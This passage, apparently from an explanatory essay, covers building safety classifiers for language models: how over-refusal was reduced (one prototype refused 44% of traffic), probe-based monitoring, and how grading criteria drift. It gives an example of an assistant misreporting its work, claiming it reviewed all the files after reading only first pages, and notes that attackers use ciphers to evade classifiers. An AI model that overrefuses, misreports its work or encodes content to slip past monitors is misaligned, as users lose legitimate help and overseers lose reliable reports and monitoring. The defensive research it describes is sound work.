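The permitted topics mattered as much as the restricted ones. An earlier prototype with different rules refused about 44% of real traffic, and a much longer list of permitted topics was one of several changes that reduced this. Adding examples of permitted topics also improved the detection of attacks by over 40%, probably because a classifier that correctly identifies harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold without raising more false alarms. Leaving a permitted topic out of the rules has much the same effect as leaving a kind of harmless case out of a seed set.

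What a model has already learned can also interfere with the rules it is given. Anthropic got better classifiers when it started from a model with no safety training than when it started from one trained to be harmless. The harmless model may have learned to treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous, while the rules restricted only chemical weapons.

The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used 3.5% as much computation as a version of the older design rebuilt for comparison. A probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. The rebuilt version refused only 0.073%, so the improvement in refusals is less clear than the saving in computation, despite the older design's earlier figure of 0.38%.

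The successor also corrects a predictable labelling error. Each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe judges the exchange token by token, and a harmful exchange may begin innocently. The researchers therefore gave more weight in training to the tokens that the probe already scored as harmful, so that the innocent openings had little influence. They needed no new labels because they knew where the existing ones were wrong.

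Poor wording can do the same damage as poor examples. In its prompt for the input classifier, Anthropic says to flag any attempt to teach the assistant "a cipher, a new language" or another form of encryption, whatever the content. Read literally, this includes a novelist explaining the grammar of an invented language. Anthropic made the rule broad on purpose, because attackers use codes to get past classifiers. But a phrase that is too broad gives the wrong answer for every case like the novelist's, and generating 10,000 examples from it reinforces the error. If the team with the ten transcripts wrote "flag replies that report success when the user's problem remains", the rule would repeat the mistake in transcript 3 in every similar case.

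Some detectors, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, take the rules as input each time they classify a case, so a team can correct a bad phrase in the rules without retraining. But in Anthropic's 2025 tests, trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused less real traffic and cost less than a larger model given its instructions in a prompt. Adding examples generally improved the larger model, so rules and examples can work together. Models have improved greatly since then, and the gap may now be smaller.

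Text invented from rules is staged. This hardly matters for chemical weapons, because the danger of a recipe doesn't depend on who wrote it, but it matters much more for deception.

### When grading changes the definition

To improve labels or rules, a team must know what it is looking for, and people often learn this only by looking at cases. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and others studied nine practitioners who were grading the outputs of language models. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which Shankar and others called *criteria drift*. Similarly, Larson and Leach had to write definitions of the 16 document categories before they could say which labels were wrong, because nobody had published any.

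Suppose that in reply 60, a reviewer finds that the assistant opened every file, read only the first page of each, and then reported, "I reviewed all the files." The reviewer decides to count this as a false claim. The reviewer may well have learned something, since the original definition did not anticipate this case. If so, the reviewer should be able to write down the new rule, and other reviewers should reach similar verdicts when they use it. The team should then apply the rule to the first 59 replies. Otherwise the collection will contain two definitions, and a reply's label will depend on when it was reviewed.

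A team can measure inconsistency by showing reviewers some replies twice without telling them. If a verdict changes although the definition has not, the reviewer was probably unsure or careless, and combining several verdicts will help. But combining verdicts from before and after a change of definition only blends the two definitions.

Reviewers may also relax a standard because the model keeps failing it. A reviewer who has read fifty replies that call untested work "verified" may see the next one as normal. To catch this, the team can keep a few early cases with agreed labels and have reviewers grade them again from time to time.

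In early experiments, Anthropic revised its definitions more deliberately. It found topics that a classifier was wrongly blocking, added them to the permitted list and retrained the classifier, which reduced false alarms. It wrote down each change and applied it to all the training data, so the data could not mix old and new definitions.

### The repairs compared

The table compares the main repairs across the five flaws. Robust averaging has much the same strengths and weaknesses as an automatic search for wrong labels, because both discount examples that do not fit the rest. Holding out a source can reveal a shared irrelevant feature but does not remove it.

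| Flaw | Experts label selected real cases | Software looks for wrong labels | A model writes variants of the seeds | Written rules replace the seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | Fixes it, if the experts agree and can see the evidence | Finds scattered errors but misses consistent ones | Copies the error | Removes the old errors, but bad wording creates new ones |
| Distorted | Supplies real cases to use instead | Little help, because the label is right | Copies the distortion and may exaggerate it | Removes the bad example, but invented ones may be distorted too |
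| Unrepresentative | Helps with cases that confuse the first model, not with kinds it always misses | Can make it worse by removing rare but correct cases | Adds new wording but few new kinds of case | Helps with every kind that the rules mention |
| Marked by a shared irrelevant feature | Helps if both classes come from the same traffic | No help | Helps only if the variants break the link between feature and label | Removes the old feature, but the generator's style may become a new one |
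| Staged | Helps if real cases exist and the experts can recognise them | No help | Produces more staged cases | No help where the label depends on intent |
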